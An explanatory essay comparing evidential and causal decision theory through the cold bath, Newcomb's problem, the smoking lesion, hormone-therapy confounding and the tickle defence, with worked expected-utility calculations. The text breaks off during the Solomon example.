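# Whether to choose an act that is evidence of a good outcome but is believed to cause a bad one

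## An act that is a good sign but does harm

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what she believes and values. Its two main versions agree about most everyday choices. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how glad she would be to learn she had performed them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the good she expects them to cause. The rankings differ when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help cause, and also does some harm. Philosophers have argued about such acts since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) reports fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

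### The cold bath

Suppose a gene protects its carriers against a serious disease and also inclines them to take cold baths. The baths have no effect on the gene or the disease, but they do slight harm by causing a chill and an unpleasant quarter of an hour. A woman who knows all this, but not whether she carries the gene, is deciding whether to take a cold bath.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Her credence that she has the gene is 0.5. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome, on a scale where each added unit matters to her as much as the last. Having the gene adds 100 units to her utility, and taking a bath subtracts 1 unit whether or not she has the gene.

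| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Cold bath | 99 | −1 |
| No bath | 100 | 0 |

Utility differs from money, and Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* gives a good example of why decision theory needs utility. You are at a bus stop on a cold night with no money, and the fare is exactly $1. A stranger offers you either a dollar or a coin flip that pays $2.02 if you win. The flip is worth more on average in money ($1.01), but the first dollar gets you home and the rest adds little. If one dollar is worth 100 units of utility to you and $2.02 is worth 102, the flip averages 51 units, so the sure dollar is much better. Decision theorists call such an average an expected utility. It weights the utility of each possible result by your credence that the result will happen.

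The woman's conditional credence P(gene given bath) is the credence in the gene that she would have if she learned only that she takes the bath. Formally, it is her credence that she both has the gene and takes the bath, divided by her credence that she takes the bath. In this example it is 0.74, and P(gene given no bath) is 0.26. Such figures could arise if, among a hundred people like her, 37 of the 50 with the gene bathe and 13 of the 50 without it bathe. Then 37 of the 50 bathers (74%) have the gene, as do 13 of the 50 people who don't bathe (26%).

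So bathers are healthier than other people, although the baths do them no good. The gene is a common cause, which is a factor that produces both the act and the outcome, so that the two are correlated although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's exact version of the idea. A common cause makes each event more probable, and the events are uncorrelated both among cases where the cause is present and among cases where it is absent. For example, carriers of the gene who bathe are no safer from the disease than carriers who don't.

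### Why the chances must depend on the act

Comparing acts case by case while ignoring conditional credences can go badly wrong, so it is not enough to note that the bath is worse by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Paul Weirich opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is "wasted effort", and if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. He concludes that he had better not study.

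Titelbaum puts utilities on the student's outcomes:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 18 | −5 |
| Don't study | 20 | −3 |

Not studying dominates studying, which means that it does better in every state, here by 2 units in each column. It is still absurd to conclude that the student should not study, because studying makes him more likely to pass and so affects which column he ends up in.

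The expected-utility theory that L. J. Savage published in 1954 multiplied the utility of each outcome by the credence in the state, which was the same for every act. Savage knew that this would fail for cases like the student's and required that the states be independent of the acts. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement and used the credence in the state given the act instead. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a student in the same position a credence of 0.9 in passing given that he studies and 0.2 given that he doesn't. With these credences and Titelbaum's utilities, studying scores 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × (−5) = 15.7 and not studying scores 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−3) = 1.6, so he should study.

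Everyone accepts that verdict, but they disagree about the sense in which a state must "depend" on an act before the act may change the state's weight. Weirich points out that if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. Conditional credences reflect evidence of every kind, even where there is no influence. A state can therefore depend on an act evidentially but not causally, as the gene does on the bath. Evidential decision theorists think the relevant kind of dependence is evidential, while causal decision theorists think only causal influence matters. Schwarz remarks that each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

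### Two ways to score an act

The evidential value of an act, V(A), is how good the agent would expect things to be on learning only that she does A. If w stands for a complete way the world might be, and u(w) for its utility, then

V(A) = the sum, over every w, of P(w given A) × u(w).

In practice nobody lists whole worlds. It is enough to divide the possibilities into a few states S that exclude one another and leave nothing out, and to add up P(S given A) × V(A and S). For the woman and her bath:

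V(bath) = 0.74 × 99 + 0.26 × (−1) = 73

V(no bath) = 0.26 × 100 + 0.74 × 0 = 26

Under EDT, one should choose the act with the highest evidential value, which here is the bath by a wide margin.

Jeffrey called this quantity desirability, and it applies to more than acts. Jeffrey's *Decision* notes that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you cannot affect the weather. The formula scores "I take a cold bath" as a piece of news, just as it scores "tomorrow will be sunny". Jeffrey thought this harmless in a theory of choice. In a line that Gallow quotes in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Jeffrey held that it makes no difference whether you compare two acts as news items or as acts, "for you make the news". The woman does make the news that she bathes, but nearly all of the 73 comes from the news that she has the gene, which she does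 not make.

Causal utility, U(A), is how good the agent expects things to be as a result of A, with her credences about matters A cannot influence left unchanged. The bath cannot influence her genes, so her credence in the gene stays at 0.5 whichever act she is considering:

U(bath) = 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × (−1) = 49

U(no bath) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

Under CDT, one should choose the act with the highest causal utility, which rules out the bath. But both rules recommend the same act to the student, because studying does influence whether he passes, and U allows his credence that he will pass to change with the act. Defining exactly what "cannot influence" covers takes some work.

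Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the letters V for an act's auspiciousness and U for its efficacy in 1978. Critics of EDT call what it recommends here "managing the news", which David Lewis described as an irrational policy in his 1981 paper *Causal decision theory*.

### When the two rules conflict

The numbers in the bath example are not special. Let some good state be worth L to the agent, let an act A cost her c more than the alternative B in every state, and let neither act have any influence on whether the good state obtains. Then

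V(A) = P(good given A) × L − c

V(B) = P(good given B) × L

and V(A) is the larger of the two exactly when

L × [P(good given A) − P(good given B)] > c.

Causal utility uses the same unconditional credence, P(good), for both acts. U(A) is P(good) × L − c and U(B) is P(good) × L, so A's utility is lower by c whatever the credences are. CDT therefore never recommends A, while EDT recommends it whenever the sign is strong enough for the stakes. A decision in which the act with the higher evidential value has the lower causal utility is a conflict case.

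For the bath, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.48 = 48 and the harm is 1. EDT's advice would be the same with a much weaker correlation, as long as the gap between the two conditional credences was above 0.01, as it is with 0.51 and 0.49.

The same inequality applies to the student as to the bath. Passing is worth 23 units to him, studying has a disutility of 2, and the gap in credence is 0.7, so the comparison is between 16.1 and 2. V is the same whether the gap comes from what the act does or only from what it indicates. Defenders of EDT regard this as a gain in simplicity, since they can do without the contested notion of a cause. Their opponents think it leaves out the one thing a person needs to know when deciding.

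Jeffrey recalls that in 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to consider that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might incline people to both. The hypothesis was wrong, but a smoker who believed it would have faced a conflict case. In Jeffrey's version, the smoker has credence 0.3 in having the bad form of the gene. People with the bad form continue smoking with probability 0.9 and develop cancer with probability 0.2; for people with the good form, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. The probability of cancer is then about 0.093 given that the smoker continues and 0.025 given that the smoker quits, although on Fisher's hypothesis quitting does not reduce anyone's risk.

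Schwarz works through a simpler model in which smoking is worth 1 unit, cancer is worth −10, and the person's credence in getting cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Smoking then has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, so under EDT this person should give up a pleasure that they firmly believe to be harmless. The tobacco companies that promoted the gene story presumably expected people who believed it to keep smoking.

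Nozick returned to a similar case of his in a reply to readers in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also causes a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should play baseball to make himself less likely to die young. Many people who agree with Nozick about this case still reason the same way about the two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

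### Newcomb's problem

Nozick presented the puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices in this situation has already forecast yours. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both or to choose by some random device. You know all this, and nothing you do now can change the contents.

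| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box corresponds to taking the bath. It is a good sign, because it is evidence that the million is in the box, but it does nothing to put the million there, and it costs $1,000 whether or not the million is there.

Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and that the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice you make. Then

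V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher evidential value when 2R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, so R must be greater than 0.5005. The general condition gives the same answer. L is 1,000,000 and c is 1,000, so the gap in credence, R − (1 − R) or 2R − 1, must exceed 0.001. At R = 0.9, Neal's illustration, one box has an evidential value of 900,000 and both boxes 101,000. Causal utility does not use R as a link between choice and contents. If q is your present credence that the million is there, one box scores 1,000,000q and both boxes score 1,000,000q + 1,000, so CDT recommends both at any level of accuracy.

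The threshold is low, although people usually describe the puzzle with an almost infallible predictor. Nozick thought near-certainty was crucial, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about that, and EDT still recommends taking one box at 0.6, since the value of one box is 600,000 and the value of both is 401,000. Gallow sets the problem on a game show where software predicts the contestants' choices with 51% reliability and the sure prize is $10,000. One door then has an evidential value of 510,000 and both doors 500,000, so EDT still recommends giving up the sure $10,000.

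*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives a more general form of the threshold. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The two rules conflict if and only if the predictor's accuracy for people who take one box and its accuracy for people who take both average more than (1 + r)/2. When r is 0.001, the threshold is again 0.5005, which Lewis calls "not a very high standard of reliability". If the second thousand dollars matters less to you than the first, r is somewhat larger and the threshold rises slightly. If the large prize is worth only ten times the small one, the threshold is 0.55.

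The average matters because a predictor can be accurate about people who take one box and inaccurate about people who take both, or the reverse. A predictor that always forecasts "one box" is right about everyone who takes one box, but its average accuracy is exactly 0.5, and its forecasts carry no information about you. If it also correctly identifies 1% of the people who take both, the average rises to 0.505. That is enough to change EDT's recommendation from both boxes to one, because the expected payoff is then 1,000,000 for one box and 991,000 for both.

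Lewis also removes details that the puzzle does not need. The forecast can come after the choice, as long as the choice does not influence it. There need not be a forecast at all, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could have been used to make one. This simpler puzzle is very similar to the bath example. You can take or leave a small, certain benefit, and there is a large benefit that you cannot affect but can learn about from your own choice.

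Whether the woman should take the bath depends on more than the arithmetic. We need an account of what it is to believe that an act makes things worse, and therefore of which of her credences U must hold fixed. The 0.74 describes people in general, and she may know something about herself, perhaps whether she feels any inclination to bathe, that means she would learn nothing more from taking the bath. It is also unclear whether she can regard the choice as up to her while treating it as a symptom of her genes. If the bath is still evidence despite these doubts, she must decide whether the certainty of losing one unit matters more than the fact that people who take the bath average 73 and people who don't average 26. A further question is whether the answer would be the same if the act were evidence about its own effects, or if the predictor worked by running a copy of the person who is choosing.

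## What it means to believe that an act causes harm

In the cold bath case, it was easy to see which credence causal utility should hold fixed, because nobody thinks that bathing changes a person's genes. Other cases are less obvious, and causal decision theorists have proposed several general ways of finding the right weights. These methods start from quite different ideas, but they all give the bath a causal utility of 49 and staying dry 50.

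The calculations below use the woman's credences in the four combinations of gene and bath, which match the hundred people described earlier:

| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Cold bath | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| No bath | 0.13 | 0.37 |

### Three definitions of causal utility

In a letter to Lewis in 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability in the formula for V with the probability of a conditional. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. The conditional is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something were so:

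U(A) = the sum, over every outcome O, of P(if A were done, O would result) × u(O)

P(gene given bath) depends only on the "cold bath" row, but the probability that she would have the gene if she bathed depends on both rows, because a counterfactual can be true of someone who stays dry. On Stalnaker's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a counterfactual is true when its second part holds in the nearest possible world where its first part holds. If she has the gene and doesn't bathe, then in the nearest world where she does bathe, she is colder but has the same genes. "If I bathed, I would have the gene" is therefore true in both cells of the gene column, and its probability is 0.37 + 0.13 = 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for "if I bathed, I would lack the gene", so U(bath) = 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × (−1) = 49. The same calculation for staying dry gives 50.

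This only works if we read the counterfactuals in a particular way. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow (2024) imagines someone who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. It can sound true to many people that if this person had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen that, and the million would have been there. It can also sound true to them that the prediction would have been the same and the person would have got nothing. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever it influences. On the first reading, the counterfactuals would again favor taking one box.

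The formula also assumes that there is always a fact about what would result. In Gallow's example, you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If you refuse, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. If "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false for that reason, each has probability zero, and the formula gives this terrible bet a value of 0, the same as refusing it.

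Lewis's version of 1981 copes with chance. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full account of how what the agent cares about depends causally on her present acts. It can give the chance of each outcome under each act without settling which outcome she would get. Then

U(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

The woman has two dependency hypotheses. According to one, she would end up with 99 if she bathed and 100 if she didn't. According to the other, she would end up with −1 if she bathed and 0 if she didn't. Her credence in each is 0.5, so bathing again scores 49 and not bathing scores 50.

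Suppose instead that the gene only changes the chance of getting the disease, which is 0.1 for carriers and 0.6 for other people, and that the disease has a disutility of 200. The gene is still worth 100 units, since it lowers the chance of a 200-unit loss by 0.5. Staying dry now has a value of −20 for carriers and −120 for others, and bathing lowers each figure by 1. U(bath) is −71 and U(no bath) is −70. The zero point differs from the earlier example, but bathing is still worse by 1, and we can calculate this without specifying whether the woman would fall ill.

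The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses the same formula but describes K as a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence. In the bath example, K specifies whether the gene is present, and the arithmetic is the same.

A third definition comes from causal modelling. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, weights each outcome by the probability that it would occur if an intervention, written do(A), made the agent perform A. An intervention sets the act from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives the rule for calculating this probability. In a graph with an arrow from each cause to what it directly affects, the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable, and the intervention deletes the factor for the variable it sets.

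In the woman's graph, arrows run from the gene to the bath and from both of them to her welfare. The credence that she has the gene and bathes is the product

P(gene) × P(bath given gene) = 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37

We condition on the bath by dividing this by 0.5, her credence that she bathes, which gives 0.74. We intervene by deleting the factor 0.74, which leaves 0.5, the proportion of carriers we would find if someone made all hundred people bathe. The expected utilities under the two interventions are therefore 49 and 50.

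Pearl thinks that conditioning on the act is plainly the wrong way to choose, because patients would then avoid the doctor to make it less likely that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. Glymour and Meek are more conciliatory in *Conditioning and Intervening*. They think that much of the dispute between the two theories is over whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. The woman gets 0.74 if she conditions on "I bathe" and 0.5 if she conditions on "an intervention makes me bathe". This doesn't settle whether she may regard her own choice as an intervention, since her gene may be influencing her as she deliberates.

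### Why the definitions agree

Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas agree about the bath because they are equivalent under two assumptions: there is always a fact about which outcome would follow each act, and each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. A dependency hypothesis is then a list that pairs each act with the outcome that would follow it. The credence that O would result from A is the total credence in the lists that pair A with O. If we substitute that total into Stalnaker's formula and group the terms by list, each list contributes its own credence times the utility of the outcome it assigns to A, and the sum of these contributions is Lewis's formula.

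Imaging, an operation central to the philosophers Howard Sobel's and James Joyce's versions of CDT, provides the link to interventions. To image on the bath, the woman moves her credence in each world where she stays dry to the nearest world or worlds where she bathes. The 0.13 for "gene, no bath" moves to "gene, bath", which brings that cell to 0.5. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are always imaging probabilities.

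The versions can give different answers when these background assumptions fail. Joyce thinks there is no answer to how likely it is that an extra child, one you never have, would grow up to be a dentist, because the facts don't make any particular figure reasonable. Lewis's way of spelling out dependency hypotheses needs such a figure, but imaging does not. Pearl objects that Lewis's "nearest world" relies on a notion of similarity that may vary from person to person, while a structural model is built from what people know about how things work. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* argues in the other direction, that fixing the problems with the interventionist proposal leads back more or less to Lewis and Skyrms. None of these disagreements affects the bath or the standard Newcomb's problem.

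### The one factor that differs

The formulas for V and U look rather different, but Gallow shows that they differ in a single factor. Divide each state of the world into two parts. K covers whatever is not causally downstream of the act, and C covers whatever is. Evidential value is then a sum over every combination of K and C:

V(A) = the sum, over K and C, of P(K and C given A) × V(A and K and C)

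By the ordinary rules of probability, P(K and C given A) equals P(K given A) × P(C given A and K). The first of these doesn't involve C, so we can take it outside the sum over C. What remains inside is the expected value of doing A if K holds, or V(A and K). So

V(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K given A) × V(A and K)

If we replace P(K given A) with P(K), we get U(A).

The act's effects are all inside V(A and K), where both theories count them in full. P(K given A) adds only what the act indicates about matters it does not influence. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the exact value of that news:

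V(A) − U(A) = the sum, over every K, of [P(K given A) − P(K)] × V(A and K)

For the bath, the correction is 0.24 × 99 + (−0.24) × (−1) = 24, and for staying dry it is −0.24 × 100 + 0.24 × 0 = −24. The difference of 48 units in the bath's favour is the advantage in news that outweighed the harm of 1 earlier. For the student deciding whether to study, passing belongs to C. As long as studying gives him no evidence about K (for example, how hard the exam is), the correction is zero and V equals U.

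P(K) is her credence in K before she has decided, so it rises if she becomes surer that she will bathe. But the same P(K) is used to evaluate both acts, so bathing remains 1 unit worse.

### Choosing the states

The formula for U goes wrong if we put the wrong things in place of K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this by describing Newcomb's problem with different states:

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
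|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Every figure is correct, but neither act dominates the other any more, because taking one box is better if the prediction is right and taking both is better if it is wrong. If the predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice you make, weighting the columns by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. EDT gives the same values, although the weights here are unconditional credences.

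The mistake is to treat the accuracy of the prediction as something you cannot influence. The forecast is already fixed, but whether it turns out to be right depends on what you do now. If the forecast was "one box", you make it right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. Let q be your credence that the forecast was "one box". If you took one box, the forecast would be right with probability q. If you took both, it would be right with probability 1 − q. Counterfactual weights therefore give

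U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = (1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

so taking both boxes is again ahead by exactly 1,000.

Each table uses states that meet one of the two kinds of independence that Schwarz distinguishes in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. "Right" and "wrong" are probabilistically independent of your choice, as EDT requires, because the prediction is equally likely to be right whatever you choose. The contents of the box are causally independent of your choice, as CDT requires. Each side can therefore draw a table that satisfies its own rule and makes its answer look obvious.

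Paul Weirich, who wrote the encyclopedia article, says that dominance settles a problem if it applies to any accurate representation of it. Without some restriction on the states, this would allow too much, because the student's table of passing and failing is also accurate, and not studying dominates in it. An evidential decision theorist will object that requiring causal independence assumes the point in dispute, which seems fair. The table with the box's contents shows what CDT recommends and why, but it can't persuade someone who doubts that causal independence is what matters.

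Lewis pointed out a more extreme failure. Suppose each state groups together worlds that are equally good for the agent, so that one state is "my life goes this well" and another is "my life goes that well". Each state then has the same utility whichever act goes with it, because the state already specifies how good the outcome is. If the weights don't depend on the act either, every act gets the same score. Lewis's remedy was to allow only dependency hypotheses as states, while Sobel and Joyce looked for formulas that give the same answer for any set of states. EDT doesn't have this problem, because V is the same however we divide the possibilities, and its defenders can reasonably count that as an advantage.

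### Bad effects, and things going worse

People often say that CDT tells us to choose the act with the best effects, but Brian Hedden thinks most of its defenders really want a different theory. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), he argues that we should judge an act by the outcomes that would be likely if we performed it, and that this is different from judging it by what it causes, and better.

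In one of Hedden's examples, you want a window broken and don't mind how it happens. Someone else's rock is already on its way and will break it. If you throw your own, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead, and the effort will tire you a little. Your throw would cause a result you want, but you have no reason to throw because the window will break anyway.

The same applies to harm. Suppose the woman is about to walk home through freezing rain, which would give her the same chill as the bath. The bath would still cause a chill if she took it, but she would be no worse off in that respect. Harm lowers the bath's causal utility relative to not taking it only if she would otherwise escape that harm.

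Hedden's second kind of case concerns acts that are good in themselves. You have an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. You like walking, and you also hope that the dessert, which someone has already made, is cake rather than jello. The walk is part of what you want, but it does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would leave it out.

Gallow replies that the "causal" in CDT has always referred to influence, not to effects in this sense. We use "cause" for a relation between particular events, such as a throw and a breakage, and this relation matters when we decide who should pay for the window. Influence concerns what is under our control, as when we ask whether leaving early affects when we arrive. Your throw would cause the breakage, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. The theory's founders sometimes wrote carelessly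 about effects, but by all their formulas, you should not throw.

Gallow uses numbers to answer the example of the walk. Suppose a walk and cake together are worth 4, either one alone is worth 2, and sitting at home with jello is worth 0. If you think cake and jello are equally likely, the walk has a causal utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and sitting at home has 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The walk's own value counts because V(A and K) is the value of the act and the state together, not of the state alone. The unpleasantness of sitting in cold water counts against the bath for the same reason, even if we think of it as part of bathing rather than an effect of it.

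The third case is harder. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic. The bets pay as follows:

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | $10 | −$1 |

Hedden argues that CDT forbids bet A, because you control neither the laws nor the distant past, and B pays more in both columns. But A seems the better choice, since you are almost certain to win $1 if you take it and certain to lose $1 if you take B.

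Gallow answers that nobody can take B while Q is true, so the $10 cell describes an impossible outcome and B does not dominate A. Gallow also argues that you can control a combination of two things without controlling either one. In a quantum example, each of two photons has a 50% chance of passing through a filter whatever you do, but you can raise the chance that both pass from 9% to 41% by choosing how the photons are correlated.

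CDT's recommendation here depends on what would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. Some philosophers think that the microscopic past would have been slightly different. On that view A would win you $1 and B would lose you $1, so CDT recommends A. Others, including Lewis, think that the past would have been the same and that a tiny violation of the actual laws would have occurred. On their view, if p is your credence that you will take A, then U(A) = 11p − 10 and U(B) = −1, so CDT recommends A only when p is above 9/11. This advice is strange, but Hedden's counterfactual theory gives it too if we read the counterfactuals in Lewis's way, so its strangeness is no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

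It seems to me that Gallow is right about the theory and Hedden is right about the slogan. Hedden and Lewis still have a real disagreement over whether there can be a fact about the chance of an outcome when there is no fact about which outcome would occur, but it does not affect the name. Believing that an act makes things worse means believing that things would go worse if one did it than if one did the alternative.

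### Uncertain and mistaken causal beliefs

An agent is often unsure what an act would do. Suppose the woman has credence 0.9 that a cold bath would leave her 1 unit worse off, and credence 0.1 that it would improve her circulation and leave her 20 units better off. She thinks the bath would probably do harm, but its expected effect is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1, so CDT recommends it. In a conflict case, then, "believed to make things worse" has to mean that the act has the lower causal utility, not just that the agent thinks it will probably do harm.

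The agent's beliefs can also be false. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that writers call expected utilities subjective without separating them from the objective facts. The paper's notation distinguishes the actual average result of making people perform an act from the average result according to the agent's causal model. CDT tells the agent to maximise the second.

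Imagine another woman who knows the same statistics about bathers but has never heard of the gene. She thinks that cold baths themselves protect against the disease. In her causal model, bathing raises the probability of protection from 0.26 to 0.74. Her causal utilities are therefore 73 for bathing and 26 for not bathing, the same as under EDT, so under CDT she should take the bath, although it would in fact only harm her. The two women have the same credences about who bathes and who has protection, and differ only in what they think causes the protection. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that a follower of CDT needs a model of what interventions would do, which correlations alone don't supply. Where such a model comes from is a separate question, although the philosopher Huw Price holds that causal belief itself rests on the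 agent's own evidence.

The opposite mistake is to believe that a harmful act is only a symptom. Schwarz's smoker values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. If the smoker accepts the tobacco companies' story about the gene and has credence 0.5 in getting cancer, the causal utilities are −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, so CDT recommends smoking. But if smoking in fact raises the probability of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8, the true expected results are EDT's figures, −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, and the smoker loses 5 units on average by following CDT's advice.

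## When a correlation is evidence for the person deciding

A correlation in a population does not give every member the same evidence. The woman in the cold bath case knows things about herself that the 74% figure doesn't take into account. If those facts already explain her inclination to bathe, taking the bath may give her no new evidence about her genes, and EDT would then agree with CDT.

### Who took the hormones

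Hormone replacement therapy relieves menopausal symptoms with oestrogen, often combined with a progestin. During the 1980s and 1990s, several observational studies linked it to a much lower risk of coronary heart disease. In these studies, researchers recorded whether women chose the therapy but did not assign it. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports a 1998 analysis that pooled the studies. The relative risk was 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for the combined treatment, so women on the combined treatment had about two thirds of other women's risk.

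The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined hormones or a placebo, and reported its results in 2002. After about five years, women on the hormones had developed coronary heart disease at a rate 29% higher than women on the placebo (hazard ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). The size of the harm was quite uncertain, but the interval didn't overlap with the one from the observational studies of the same combination, which ran from 0.53 to 0.84.

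One explanation is that the women who chose the treatment differed from those who didn't. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* describes a "healthy user" bias in which women on hormones tended to be healthier and of higher socioeconomic status, and were more likely to exercise and seek medical care. They would have had less heart disease even without the hormones. Random assignment removes this bias because a woman's income and habits don't affect which pills she gets.

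This may not explain the whole difference. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes that women in the trial were 63.2 years old on average, and many were more than ten years past the menopause, while some of the observational studies included women who had started treatment near its onset. The hormones may affect these two groups differently. The trial also had an oestrogen-only arm, which *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports ran until 2004 without a significant increase in coronary heart disease. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies, again finds fewer heart attacks among users in the observational studies (a ratio of 0.79). It also finds that the women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease. Both explanations are probably partly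 right.

A woman might believe that the pills would slightly harm her heart, and that users seem to benefit only because healthier people take them. If she learned that a stranger took the pills, she should become a little more confident that the stranger's heart was healthy. But she already knows her own income, how much she exercises and how often she sees a doctor. If those factors explain why users are healthier, her own decision to take the pills gives her no reason to expect a healthier heart.

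### Screening off

A fact screens off an act from an outcome if, once the fact is known, the act gives no further evidence about the outcome. In symbols, F screens off A from O when

P(O given F and A) = P(O given F)

The gene in the bath example screens off bathing from the disease, but this doesn't help the woman because she doesn't know whether she has the gene. She needs a fact that also screens off bathing from the disease and that she can find out before she decides.

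Suppose that the gene leads people to bathe only by giving them an urge to do so, which they can feel. The urge occurs in 90% of people with the gene and 10% of people without it. People with the urge bathe with probability 0.8 and people without it bathe with probability 0.2, whatever their genes. Then

P(bath given gene) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(bath given no gene) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

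Half the population has the gene, and it follows that half the population bathes, so P(gene given bath) is also 0.74 and P(gene given no bath) is 0.26, as before. In a group of a hundred people, the numbers are:

| | Gene | No gene | Share with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, bathes | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Urge, doesn't bathe | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| No urge, bathes | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| No urge, doesn't bathe | 4 | 36 | 10% |

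Bathers as a whole are much more likely to have the gene. But among the 50 people with the urge, bathers and non-bathers are equally likely to have it, and the same is true among the 50 people without the urge. A woman who notices the urge therefore has a credence of 0.9 in the gene whether or not she goes on to bathe:

V(bath) = 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (−1) = 89

V(no bath) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

If she notices that she has no urge, the values are 9 and 10. Either way, EDT now recommends staying dry. The urge is very good news, but she already has that news when she decides, and sitting in cold water wouldn't add to it.

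### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s Ellery Eells, Terence Horgan and Richard Jeffrey defended EDT along these lines. Philosophers call the argument the tickle defence, after the idea that the common cause produces a noticeable "tickle", such as an urge. They usually discuss it using the smoking lesion, which is Fisher's story with a lesion (a patch of abnormal tissue) in place of the gene. Susan believes the story and would enjoy smoking, but smoking seems to be a sign that she will get cancer. Sjölander points out that statisticians ordinarily call this confounding.

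Neal knows of nobody who thinks that Susan should abstain, given her beliefs. EDT therefore needs to explain why it does not tell her to. The defence has three premises:

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by making them want to.
2. Susan knows how much she wants to smoke.
3. Among people who want to smoke as much as she does, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't.

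If all this is true, Susan's credence in getting cancer, c, is the same for both acts. In the model from Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, so smoking has an evidential value of 1 − 10c and abstaining has −10c. The value of smoking is higher by 1 whatever c is. The earlier values of −7 and −2 came from giving Susan the credences of someone who knows nothing about her own desires.

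Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper describes a case in which the common cause is harder to feel. King Solomon wants another man's wife, and knows that it would be unjust to send for her. He has also learned that a king's charisma depends on his genes and early childhood. Kings without charisma tend to act unjustly and to lose their thrones in revolts, but the revolts are caused by their ignoble bearing, not their injustice. Solomon doesn't know whether he has charisma. Sending for the woman would be a sign that his subjects will overthrow him, but it would do nothing to cause the revolt.

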